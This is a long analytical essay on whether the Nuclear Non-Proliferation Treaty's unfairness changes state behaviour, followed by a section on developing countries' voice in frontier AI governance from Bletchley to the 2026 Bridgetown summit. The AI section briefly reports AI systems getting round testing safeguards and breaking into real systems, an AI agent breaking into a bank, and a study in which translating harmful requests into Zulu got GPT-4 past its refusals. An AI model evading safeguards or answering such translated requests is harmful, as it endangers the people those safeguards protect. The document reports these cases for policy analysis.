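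But this shows only that they would have extended the treaty, not that they had to make it permanent. Indonesia's proposal would have kept every neighbour bound for successive 25-year periods until a majority voted to end the arrangement, and few governments would ever have voted for that. For the same reason, the proposal seems to have offered the non-nuclear states little leverage, because the nuclear powers could have counted on renewal. A green-light extension would have given the non-nuclear states more power, but it would also have raised the risk that a quarrel over something else, such as Israel or Iran, would end the treaty.

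In 1995 the non-nuclear states probably gave up a modest but useful source of leverage, a date by which the nuclear powers had to ask for their support. Nobody can know how much disarmament it would have achieved, and Craig and colleagues concede that it is impossible to say whether a harder line would have worked. The non-nuclear states can still withdraw one by one, but each would lose the treaty's protection and attract suspicion, and only North Korea has tried it. Dhanapala called mass withdrawal the nightmare that broken promises might eventually produce, but after three decades there is no sign of it.

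### Permanent commitments and future promises

In 1995, as when they first joined the treaty, the non-nuclear states carried out their side of the bargain before the nuclear powers carried out theirs. Any party that makes a permanent commitment in return for a promise of future action risks not getting what it was promised. Trust may be enough where the parties will need each other again soon. Otherwise, the party that goes first needs protection in the agreement, such as a date for renewal, a penalty for delay, or a commitment that grows only as the other side fulfills its own.

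A renewal date also has drawbacks. Onderco cites research by Barbara Koremenos, who found that about half of international security treaties have a time limit, with an average term of five years. Governments use time limits when they don't know how power or technology will change. But a time limit also makes the agreement harder to rely on, and it gives bargaining power only to parties that could accept the agreement ending.

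The 1995 promises also differed in who had to carry them out. Diplomats could finish a test ban text by 1996 because they controlled the drafting, but bringing it into force depended on the US Senate and on states outside the NPT. The Middle East zone depended on Israel, which was not a party to the NPT. A government negotiating a similar deal should ask for something the other side can deliver by itself, and should get it before making any concession it cannot reverse.

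## Whether a sense of injustice changes what states do

States without nuclear weapons have complained about the NPT since before it opened for signature, yet nearly all of them joined it and stayed. The complaint may have little influence on what governments do, or it may affect decisions other than whether to join or stay. Diplomats debate this as "linkage", the claim that slow disarmament by the nuclear powers makes it harder to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

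Much of the argument runs together four different things that an aggrieved state might do:

- build nuclear weapons
- leave the NPT
- refuse further duties, such as stricter inspections
- decline to help enforce the rules against someone else

Building a bomb takes years and may bring sanctions or air strikes, while abstaining in a vote takes almost no effort and carries almost no risk. Resentment that is far too weak to make a government build a bomb could still be enough to make it abstain, so we can't learn much about one outcome from a study of another.

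### Why unfairness might matter, and why it might not

Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, sorted the arguments he could identify for and against linkage into five groups: security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. In a shorter version for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* (2013), he separated direct from indirect effects. The effect is direct if the nuclear powers' weapons prompt another country to build its own, and indirect if their broken promises make other countries less willing to help stop a third country's bomb programme.

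An unfair rule could lose support in several ways. Governments may obey a rule they think legitimate even when nobody is watching, and look for ways round one they think illegitimate. They may also withhold cooperation because the nuclear powers have withheld theirs. At home, the opposition can easily attack a president who accepts tougher inspections while the United States builds new missiles. There is also a psychological reason, which is that people will often accept a loss to resist unfair treatment. In a well-known experiment, players offered a small share of some money often refuse it, although refusing leaves them with nothing. Knopf thinks the combination of norms and psychology is the strongest reason to expect linkage. A government might withhold cooperation out of anger, even though it would be less safe if another state got nuclear weapons.

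The sceptics whom Tannenwald describes think that security alone decides what states do about nuclear weapons. Alliances are some evidence for this view, since a state with a reliable nuclear-armed ally can do without the bomb. According to the Arms Control Association, American officials have counted 31 countries under the US "nuclear umbrella", and a government advisory board called it the most important reason many allies had renounced the bomb, though that is the officials' judgement of their own policy. Coercion also works whether or not anyone thinks it fair. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s and 1980s to stop secret nuclear work, and both stopped.

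Some sceptics even expect disarmament to make America's allies nervous enough to build their own nuclear weapons. Knopf doubts this, because an earlier project he led found that allies pay little attention to the size of the American arsenal. They judge the United States by the quality of the relationship and how closely it consults them.

Knopf concludes that signs of real commitment to disarmament would strengthen support for non-proliferation, though probably only modestly. He reasons that the arguments against a link between the two don't hold everywhere, so some link probably exists. The sceptics' argument that regional rivals drive proliferation, for example, doesn't rule out a link in India's case, because its rival China is one of the five nuclear-weapon states.

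Knopf's overview of the debate is useful, but it weighs the arguments without testing them on new data, so it is a weak test of them and leaves unclear how common exceptions are. The Indian example also has little to do with fairness, because Indian leaders who feared China's bomb would have feared it just as much under a treaty they considered completely fair.

### Building the bomb

Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, tested part of the question by comparing the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 with whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons. He found no statistical relationship, even when he measured American weapons in other ways or looked at subsets of the data.

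The study is good evidence against the claim, sometimes made by American politicians, that other countries will lose interest in the bomb if the United States cuts its stockpile. It is much weaker evidence about fairness because, as Knopf also points out, the grievance is less about the number of weapons than about signs that nuclear-armed states mean to keep them for good. If a government halved its arsenal and ordered new missiles in the same year, Kroenig's measure would record only the cut.

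The size of the American arsenal in any given year is also the same for every other country. The test therefore has to rely mostly on changes over time, and much else changed between 1945 and 2011, including the end of the Cold War and the spread of nuclear know-how. *Conventional Arms and Nuclear Peace* (2017) makes a different criticism, that Kroenig left out where the United States stations its forces. It argues that governments are more likely to confront American conventional power than American nuclear weapons, and therefore more likely to fear it. If that is right, Kroenig looked at the wrong American weapons, but fairness is still no more important than he thought.

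The history since the Cold War doesn't support a simple link either. Scheinman (2020), a former American envoy on non-proliferation, wanted to keep disarmament and non-proliferation together as policy, but in *Making Sense of the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide* he called the evidence connecting them thin. Iran and North Korea sped up their secret programmes while the United States and Russia were making their deepest nuclear cuts. In the same period, South Africa dismantled its bombs, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. Scheinman thinks security best explains why states have built the bomb, with prestige and regime survival as additional motives, and he finds no case that failures of arms control can explain.

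The evidence for alliances is stronger. *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Gartzke and Kroenig 2014) introduces a set of statistical studies of what governments can do to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. In one of them, Bleek and Lorber found that states with a nuclear-armed protector were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Earlier researchers had disagreed about this, and Bleek and Lorber used better data to work out why. But protectors choose whom to protect, so some of these states may have been unlikely to want nuclear weapons anyway.

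Brown and Kaplow studied the IAEA's technical aid, which is one way of delivering the peaceful nuclear technology promised in Article IV. They found that countries that received help with making nuclear fuel were more likely to go on to acquire nuclear weapons. The aid may not have been the cause, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for this kind of help. Still, the finding complicates the case for the nuclear powers keeping their side of the bargain, because delivering on this promise could make the treaty fairer but the world less safe.

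There is little evidence that a sense of unfairness makes states build nuclear weapons. India is the most plausible case, since its officials complained of discrimination in private as well as in public, but they were also worried about China and Pakistan. Statistics are unlikely to settle the question, because only nine states have nuclear weapons today and five of them had the bomb before the NPT existed.

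### Staying in a treaty one calls unfair

*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the NPT. When North Korea first gave notice in 1993, it accused the IAEA of bias. But inspectors had already found signs that it was hiding plutonium, so the accusation was almost certainly a pretext.

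Members could also weaken the treaty by staying in it and ignoring it. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to measure whether membership restrains them. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why this is hard. Governments choose whether to join, and many joined because they had no interest in the bomb. Those that did want it had good reason to hide that. Simply comparing members with non-members would therefore credit the treaty with restraint that would have happened anyway. Of thirteen statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu listed, six linked membership with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

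Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in each year, given its circumstances. They then compared members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. In this matched sample, the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members. The matching can't account for a government's secret desire for the bomb, and researchers disagree about when several secret programmes began and ended. But by Fuhrmann and Lupu's checks, a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

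This is probably the best statistical evidence that the NPT works, and it counts against the view that an unequal treaty cannot work. But the study did not measure what members thought of the treaty, so it does not show that fairness is unimportant. A fairer treaty might have restrained more of them, or restrained them for longer.

Two accounts of why states comply give more weight to power. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2015 that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Each wanted to share the burden of enforcement and to be sure that the other would not take advantage while it restrained its own friends. *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) collects historians' and political scientists' reviews of the theory. One reviewer, Hal Brands, points out that collusion works only if most states comply voluntarily, because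 even superpowers can't coerce everyone, and that states comply because they expect their rivals to go without the bomb too.

On this theory, a non-nuclear state cares most about equal treatment among the states that gave up the bomb. It cares less about whether the superpowers disarm than about whether a neighbor gets away with cheating. This would explain why Israel's arsenal bothers Egypt more than France's does, and why India's exemption caused such resentment in Pakistan.

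Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Cold War history, using some archival sources. Another reviewer, Leopoldo Nuti, thought they gave too much weight to France's quarrels with NATO and to the Sino-Soviet split. He put more weight on Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and on the superpowers' ability to destroy each other, which pushed them to stabilise Europe generally. Whoever is right, the evidence comes from one pair of rivals in one period, and Washington and Moscow cooperate much less today.

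In a 2022 book, Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues that countries joined the NPT and later agreements mainly because of American pressure. Her case studies include Japan, Indonesia and Egypt. Governments already close to Washington usually needed only diplomacy, while others needed rewards or threats. This account fits the campaign to extend the NPT in 1995 well. Its weakness is that countries close to the United States differ from others in many ways, and some would have joined without being asked. Gibbons also regards the growing quarrel over disarmament as a danger to the regime. Fairness can still matter in her theory, because a government that thinks a rule unjust may demand more in return for accepting it.

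### Do fair agreements last longer?

Albin, whose standards of fairness come up in the debate about the bargain, has argued that arms control agreements last only when they balance the essential concerns of all parties. She and the negotiation researcher Daniel Druckman have since tested related ideas on larger sets of cases. Neither of their studies directly tests her claim, because they measured how long agreements lasted only in the study that was not about arms control.

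*Bargaining over Weapons* compared ten two-party and ten multilateral arms control negotiations. Fair procedure was associated with more effective talks in the two-party cases, though half of those cases accounted for most of the effect. It made no clear difference in the multilateral cases, where a fair distribution of benefits and burdens was associated with more substantial agreements. The study offers some support for the view that fair terms help negotiators agree on more, but it does not show whether states still keep their word twenty years later.

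*Distributive justice and the durability of peace agreements* covers sixteen agreements, most of them from the early 1990s and most meant to end civil wars. Druckman and Albin had coders judge how central four principles of justice were to each text: equality, proportionality, compensation and need. Druckman and Albin then followed each agreement for five years. Agreements in difficult conflicts tended to do badly, but less so when these principles were central to the terms. Equality accounted for most of this effect.

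The study covers only sixteen cases, and a government and a rebel army sharing one country differ greatly from 191 states sharing a treaty. The coders also judged the texts without relying on what the parties thought of them. This made the coding more reliable, but the study therefore measured whether the terms were fair, not whether the parties felt a sense of injustice. The NPT does not fit the pattern, since it is openly unequal but has lasted for 56 years.

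*Justice and Negotiation* (Druckman and Wagner, 2016), a review, describes another comparison of historical agreements, in which fair distribution was again more central to those that lasted. Fair procedure improved some outcomes but had no clear relation to how long the agreements lasted. If that applies to the NPT, making its conferences more inclusive will do less to help the treaty last than changing what its members give and get. But the review warns that causes are hard to infer from historical cases. Parties who trust each other may write fairer terms and also keep them, in which case the fairness of the terms would explain little of why the agreements lasted.

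### Brazil and the Additional Protocol

The evidence for linkage is better in cases where governments refuse new duties. Scheinman, who doubts most claims of linkage, reports that non-nuclear states withhold support for non-proliferation measures as leverage for disarmament. Proposals to make stricter inspections a legal standard, discourage abuse of the withdrawal clause and limit the spread of enrichment plants have made no progress despite years of debate. Opponents openly say that they should not have to do more until the nuclear powers do.

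Most of the stricter inspections come from the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its basic agreement with the IAEA. The agency's board approved a model text in 1997, after inspectors had missed a large secret nuclear programme in Iraq. Inspectors mainly check declared nuclear material under the basic agreement. A state that adopts the protocol must also report on uranium mines, research and the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can then visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, often with a day's notice, and take samples to look for traces of secret work.

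Brazil has never accepted the protocol. It has a uranium enrichment plant at Resende, and its navy is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. In the 1980s its armed forces ran a secret nuclear programme outside international inspection. Civilian governments ended the secrecy, the 1988 constitution limited nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, and Brazil joined the NPT in 1998. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) treats Brazil's hesitation over the NPT and then over the protocol as signs of a lasting tension in the country's view of itself as a nuclear country.

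Brazil's government has officially cited unfairness as a reason for refusing further restrictions under the NPT. In its National Defence Strategy of December 2008, it said it would accept none until the nuclear-weapon states had made progress on their own disarmament. The complaint was not new, since Brazil had helped found the New Agenda Coalition ten years earlier, and Brazil has kept making it. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor records that at a 2023 meeting of the ban treaty's members, Brazil welcomed the treaty's growth while the rest of the disarmament regime was struggling.

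Brazil also has reasons for refusing the Additional Protocol that it would have under any treaty. The protocol would give inspectors wider access, including to workshops that make centrifuge parts, and the navy does not want outsiders learning about its submarine. In 2004, four years before the defence strategy made disarmament the condition for accepting the protocol, Brazil put up panels at Resende to keep IAEA inspectors from seeing its centrifuges, saying that it had to protect commercial secrets. The two sides agreed later that year on a way to verify the plant without showing inspectors the whole machine.

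Another reason is that Brazil already has an unusual inspection system. In 1991 it and Argentina set up ABACC, a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites. The two countries, ABACC and the IAEA then made an agreement, in effect since 1994, that covers all nuclear material in both countries. The Loop's *A plea from South America for diverse perspectives on nuclear politics* points out that the two countries had therefore accepted most of the NPT's demands before they joined it, under an arrangement they had designed themselves and considered fair. Brazil argues that ABACC makes the protocol unnecessary. This is partly true, since mutual inspection gives both countries good knowledge of each other's declared plants, but ABACC does not give the IAEA the protocol's wider powers to look for undeclared ones.

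The arrangement has also limited the consequences of refusing the protocol. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided that countries buying enrichment technology should have the protocol in force, but it accepted a regional inspection system as an alternative for the time being, which suited Argentina and Brazil.

A shared sense of injustice isn't enough to make a state refuse the protocol. The members of the New Agenda Coalition make much the same complaint about disarmament, but Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa have all accepted the protocol, and only Brazil and Egypt have not. Egypt ties its refusal to Israel's arsenal, and Brazil has centrifuges and a submarine programme to protect. South Africa also once enriched uranium, and had more reason than most to feel that it had already done its share, but it accepted the protocol in 2002.

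A sense of unfairness was probably a supporting cause of Brazil's refusal to sign. The technology and the navy gave the government a reason to refuse, ABACC made refusing easier, and the complaint about disarmament supplied a public justification that other governments respected. The complaint may also have made the policy harder to reverse, because a later president who signed would seem to be giving up a principle as well as a trade secret. It seems to be more than a pretext, because Brazil has argued the same thing for so long. But another round of US and Russian cuts would probably not be enough to get Brazil to sign, since it did not sign after New START.

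The grievance affects what states do together more than what they do individually. More than 140 states, including many in the Global South, have accepted the protocol. Indonesia, a leading critic of the nuclear powers, did so in 1999. Yet the same Global South countries have supported the Non-Aligned Movement's insistence that the protocol remain voluntary. At a conference that works by consensus, a few determined governments can block a new rule, and the rest lose little by supporting them.

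### Helping to punish others

Kroenig also looked at enforcement and found no relationship between the size of the American arsenal and how states voted on non-proliferation in the UN Security Council. The same doubts about arsenal size apply here. Council votes are also a poor measure of Global South views, since the five nuclear-weapon states hold a third of the seats.

In February 2006 the IAEA's board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Brazil, India and Egypt voted in favour, while South Africa and Indonesia were among five states that abstained. Egypt had wanted the resolution to mention a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, an indirect reference to Israel, and voted yes once the text included this. Egypt's complaint about double standards made its support conditional but did not prevent it.

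In June 2010 Brazil and Turkey voted against new Security Council sanctions on Iran. If progress on disarmament made states more willing to help with enforcement, they should have been more willing then, because Obama and Medvedev had signed New START in April and the Review Conference had ended in agreement less than two weeks before the vote. But Brazil and Turkey had just negotiated their own nuclear fuel swap with Iran, and the United States had pushed ahead with sanctions anyway. The two countries may well have felt that the great powers had treated them unfairly, but their complaint was about who gets to conduct diplomacy, and more warhead cuts would not have resolved it.

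Fairness explains some recent refusals poorly. The Loop's *The Global South in a changing nuclear order* describes how Brazil and South Africa abstained on parts of a 2023 IAEA resolution on nuclear safety in Ukraine. Those paragraphs demanded that Russia return the Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant to Ukrainian control, which the two states thought went beyond the agency's functions. In 2025 the non-aligned members of the NPT declined to criticise Russia's nuclear threats at a preparatory meeting.

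Governments that resent nuclear privilege would be expected to be especially willing to condemn Russia for threatening Ukraine, which had given up nuclear weapons. But Brazil and South Africa belong to BRICS with Russia, and many other non-aligned states buy its grain, arms or reactors. Some may also have remembered Western governments breaking international law without penalty. Either ties to Russia or distrust of the West would lead a government to stay silent, so its motive can't be inferred from its votes alone.

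When the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards duties in June 2025, nineteen states voted for the resolution, three voted against and eleven abstained. Abstentions are especially hard to interpret. A government may abstain because it objects to selective enforcement, expects a war to follow, wants to stay on good terms with Iran, or thinks the decision is premature.

### What surveys add

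Survey experiments, unlike votes, can isolate causes. Researchers give randomly chosen groups slightly different information, so any consistent difference in their answers must come from that information.

*Public Support for Nuclear Proliferation* (Spektor, Fasolin and Camargo, 2022) reports such an experiment in Brazil. Groups read about different threats and allies, then said whether Brazil should acquire nuclear weapons. The external threat had a large effect on support. A conference summary by Spektor and Fasolin adds that support was lower when Brazil had a powerful country to protect it. People who strongly valued security, tradition and conformity reacted more strongly in both directions. FGV, the researchers' university, says in *Research reveals that, in the case of a serious military threat* that they left the possible aggressor unnamed so that feelings about a particular country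 would not affect the answers.

This is good evidence that ordinary Brazilians think about nuclear weapons much as the sceptics of linkage say governments do. But the researchers varied danger and protection rather than unfairness, so the experiment cannot show that unfairness would have had less effect. They also asked about building a weapon, which is the outcome that fairness was least likely to affect.

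An experiment on climate policy comes closer to testing wounded pride. Williamson's *How citizens’ nationalist sentiments shape responses to foreign climate criticism* summarises work in Latin America by Spektor, Fasolin and Umberto Mignozzetti. People with a strong national identity reacted especially badly when foreigners criticised their country's environmental record, whoever the critics were and however they put it. Even so, few of these people wanted to leave international climate agreements. The NPT's history looks similar, with much resentment and almost no departures. The comparison is only an analogy, because leaving a climate agreement does not frighten neighbouring states as leaving the NPT would.

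Survey experiments on the ban treaty (TPNW) have mostly involved rich countries. Gibbons, Jonathon Baron and Stephen Herzog ran them in Japan and the United States and found that most respondents supported nuclear disarmament, though support weakened when people read arguments against the treaty. These results are evidence about whether a ban can influence voters in a nuclear-armed state or one of its allies, but not about how people in Nigeria or Indonesia react when a nuclear power breaks its word.

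*Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* reports the survey with the widest reach, a non-experimental poll of 27,250 people in 24 countries on six continents in 2023. Around the world, people approved of nuclear arsenals for deterrence and also wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons. Someone who says the nuclear powers should disarm may therefore feel no great resentment that they haven't, so support for disarmament may be a poor measure of perceived injustice.

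The Munich Security Conference's *Standard Deviation* (2024) drew on a survey about Western double standards in nine populous countries of the Global South, but it dealt with international rules in general. No published experiment seems to have told people in such countries about the nuclear powers' broken promises and then asked whether their own government should accept stricter inspections, though such an experiment would be fairly cheap.

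### How strong the evidence is, and what would settle it

| What a state might do | Evidence that a sense of injustice is a cause | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Build nuclear weapons | Weak. Statistics show no link with the American arsenal, but nobody has tested resentment itself | Rivals, lack of a protector, prestige |
| Leave the NPT | Almost none. One state has announced its withdrawal, and its complaint looks like a pretext | The treaty's benefits, and fear of sanctions or attack, keep others in |
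| Refuse further duties | Moderate. Governments openly make disarmament their condition, but many with the same complaint accept the duties | Commercial secrets, military plans, bargaining tactics |
| Decline to help enforce the rules | Mixed. Complaints sometimes raise the price of a vote | Trade, alliances, doubts about sanctions or war |

Supporters of linkage therefore have their best evidence for the claim that unfairness makes the regime harder to improve. They have much less evidence that it will cause the regime to collapse. A treaty that can't adapt may still fail later, though, for reasons that no study of past decisions would detect.

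A decisive test would first need to measure how unfair each government thought the rules were before it made its decision. Speeches are inadequate evidence because a government can decide to complain before it has seen the terms, as Haksar's 1968 instructions show. Private papers and confidential interviews would be better, though governments release the papers decades later.

The test would also need the nuclear powers' behaviour to change for reasons unrelated to other states' security. Arms cuts are a poor test because they usually come when tension is falling, which makes it easier for other states to cooperate anyway. The US Senate's rejection of the test ban treaty in 1999 is a better case, because party politics had a lot to do with it. Researchers could compare governments that had cared a great deal about the test ban with governments that had not, and see whether the first group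 became slower to accept the Additional Protocol. They would have to match the countries on rivals, alliances and enrichment technology, and choose which outcomes to measure before looking at the data.

Experiments with serving diplomats would also help. Diplomats could read versions of the same proposal that differ in whether the nuclear powers accept matching duties, and then advise their governments on whether to agree. Druckman notes in a review that laboratory studies are good at isolating causes and case studies are closer to real negotiations, so the two make up for each other's weaknesses.

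The nuclear powers could also learn a lot by meeting a condition that other governments have set. If all five accepted full inspection of their civilian plants and began serious disarmament talks, Brazil would have to sign the protocol or give another reason for refusing. Its response would be informative only if the offer were real and Brazil had said in advance how much progress was enough.

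## Who has a say in frontier AI governance

Critics of the NPT object to an existing treaty, but nothing comparable limits frontier AI yet, so developing countries complain mainly about who is drafting the rules. A few rich governments and the companies that build the strongest models have written most of the commitments so far. These are voluntary, but they may set the terms of any later treaty.

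The nuclear negotiations suggest that states gain some influence over a treaty by helping to draft it. Pressure from non-aligned states helped get disarmament into the NPT, but it did not secure the specific arms cuts that India and Egypt wanted.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and chose the guests. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China and India, signed the summit's declaration along with the European Union. The declaration focused on the most capable models and the catastrophic harm they might cause. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African signatories, and Brazil and Chile were the only Latin American ones. Countries and companies also agreed that states should test new models before release, and several governments set up AI safety institutes.

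At the Seoul summit in May 2024, only ten countries, all of them rich, and the EU signed the leaders' declaration. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, lists India, China, Brazil and South Africa among the notable omissions. The next day, ministers from a wider group of 27 countries, including India, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria, endorsed a separate statement. Sixteen AI companies also made their own safety commitments in Seoul.

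France and India co-chaired the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Nearly sixty countries endorsed a statement on inclusion, human rights and sustainability, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain said the text was unclear about global governance and too weak on national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, wanted to discuss AI's opportunities and complained about European regulation. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name.

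The pressure to talk less about catastrophe came from developing countries and also from two of the governments that had done most to put AI safety on the agenda, which were losing interest in it.

New Delhi hosted the fourth global AI summit in February 2026, the first in a developing country. More than 100 countries sent delegations, and the organisers focused on farming, health, education and access to AI. Singh and colleagues count 92 countries that endorsed the summit's declaration, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia.

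| Summit | Who endorsed the declaration | Notable absences | References to "AI safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia | 15 |
| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | India, China, Brazil, South Africa | 14 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, Britain | 6 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | No leading AI power | 0 |

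The trend is real, though counting a phrase is a crude way to measure an agenda. The New Delhi text does discuss "secure and trusted" AI, and one of the summit's working groups proposed a shared library of safety tests for use in the Global South. But the declaration with the widest support also places the fewest demands on frontier companies, which is awkward for anyone who wants a fair limit on superintelligence. Thirteen firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised in New Delhi to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test them better in neglected languages. These promises could help developing countries but would not limit what anyone can build.

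### How many countries have taken part

In September 2024 an advisory body appointed by António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, published *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and the principles of the G20 and of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of the initiatives, and that only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States belonged to all seven.

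The second of these findings follows from the choice of initiatives. One of the seven initiatives was a G7 statement that only G7 members could join, so no other country could have belonged to all seven. The sample also left out the UN, where every member has a vote. The General Assembly had adopted two AI resolutions by consensus earlier that year, one led by the United States and one by China. The figure of 118 is still a fair measure of exclusion from the smaller groups, where governments had done most of their work on frontier models.

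Nobody seems to have repeated the count since. If the New Delhi declaration were an eighth initiative, no more than about a hundred UN members would now belong to none. In November 2026, according to allAfrica (2026), Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That can't be literally true, because it would leave only 82 UN members that had, and 92 countries had endorsed the New Delhi declaration five months before the Dialogue. He may have meant the smaller initiatives that the advisory body counted.

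The numbers are low despite growing interest. The UN's envoy for digital technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in 2026, compared with three in 2017. But attendance gives countries little influence. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) observe that it is easy to add developing countries to a list of signatories but much harder to equip them to evaluate a model, regulate what their ministries buy or get access to computing power. Delegates who cannot check a company's claim that its model is safe have to rely on someone else's assessment.

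### Three different complaints

Critics of the summits often combine three complaints: that poorer countries have no part in the decisions, that those who decide worry about distant dangers and neglect present harms, and that talk of safety is a cover for commercial advantage. Any one could be true without the others, and each calls for a different remedy.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in November 2026 that small states often get no chance to give their views on rules that apply to them. According to allAfrica, she agreed that a company whose AI agent broke into a Barbadian bank should have to pay for it. She also wanted her government to be able to shut off a company's models in an emergency, with a "kill switch" as a condition of sale. The switch would protect Barbados from a product it had bought but would not affect a dangerous system running in another country, so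 on superintelligence a small state needs some influence over what others build.

The economic side of this complaint is about dependence. In *AI and the Global South*, a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, Danish (2026) warns that these countries could be "locked into a dependent role" as suppliers of data and cheap labour while the profits go elsewhere. The South African scholar Rachel Adams argues in *The New Empire of AI* that the technology is widening inequalities that colonialism created. Danish wants developing countries to lead in global AI governance and each country to fit its regulation to its own needs. Those aims are compatible for most uses of AI, but they conflict if lax rules in one country could allow the release of a system that endangers everybody.

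Plenty of evidence supports the complaint about neglected harms. In 2021 and 2022 an OpenAI contractor paid workers in Kenya less than two dollars an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid them. A UN scientific panel reported in November 2026 that AI models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Moving the summit to a developing country did not end this neglect. The Tribune's *India’s AI ambition faces structural limits* complains that India's 5.8 million technology-service workers, whose entry-level jobs AI threatens, had no organised presence in the main forums in New Delhi.

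It has become harder, though, to call loss of control a distant worry. The leaders who signed the appeal published by Finland's president in September 2026 cited AI systems that had already got round testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. Present and catastrophic risks also overlap. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into Zulu and other languages with little training data, and GPT-4 answered many that it refused in English. This gap made GPT-4 less safe for Zulu speakers and gave anyone with a translation tool a way round its safeguards. Better testing in neglected languages would have helped with both problems.

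Critics who suspect commercial motives say the leaders exaggerate the danger to get rules that keep competitors out, such as licences that only large firms can afford or limits on models that anyone can download. China made a version of this accusation in its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit and a day after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports. China objected to exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and to the use of technological monopolies and coercion to disrupt supply chains.

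A company can profit from a true warning, so its profit motive is weak evidence about whether the danger is real. The motive is still a good reason to examine who a proposed rule would burden. A company might support a ban on downloadable models to beat competitors, but its support for limits on its own largest training runs is hard to explain that way.

The US government's behaviour does not fit well with the accusation that safety rules are mainly a way to protect the American lead. If they were, Washington would presumably be promoting them. But Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, rejected global AI governance outright, while leading AI companies at the same summit called for international coordination. The United States pursues its advantage more openly, through Pax Silica, a coalition on minerals, chips and AI. IANS's *AI security* (2026) reported in June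 that the coalition had grown to 24 countries.

### What China and the BRICS countries propose

China's 2023 initiative says that all countries, whatever their size or strength, have an equal right to develop and use AI. It supports discussion within the UN and a stronger voice for developing countries. In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai.

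The leaders of the BRICS countries, among them Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, had met in Rio de Janeiro earlier that month. In their statement on AI, they called for governance centred on the UN, respect for national sovereignty, and access to the technology for developing countries. President Lula of Brazil said at the meeting that AI must not become a privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for the very rich.

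These proposals address exclusion more directly than the early summits did. They do much less about superintelligence. China's initiative says that AI must stay under human control, but an equal right to develop AI is hard to reconcile with a ban on developing superintelligence, and nothing in the text would stop a Chinese company from trying to build it.

China's position also complicates its claim to speak for excluded countries. Cai and Guan, who work in Shanghai, group China with the United States and the EU as a source of rules and technology that others have to adapt to. An organisation in Shanghai could give poorer members influence over the most advanced developer outside the United States, or its members could be little more than China's customers. The outcome would depend on how members voted and whether they could examine Chinese models.

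### The UN's panel, dialogue and proposed framework

In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's forty experts, whose appointment the United States voted against, gather evidence but do not write rules. Every government can speak in the Dialogue, but the Dialogue's decisions are not binding. Guterres told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). This is a modest but practical benefit for a ministry with no AI specialists.

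Guterres also said in September that voluntary pauses by companies would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

On 23 November 2026 Guterres and Mottley held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, the capital of Barbados. Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country could apply it. Three days earlier, Gill had described the idea as "not a treaty" and "not regulation" in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions. It would therefore help small states judge the models they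 import without forbidding large states to build anything. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

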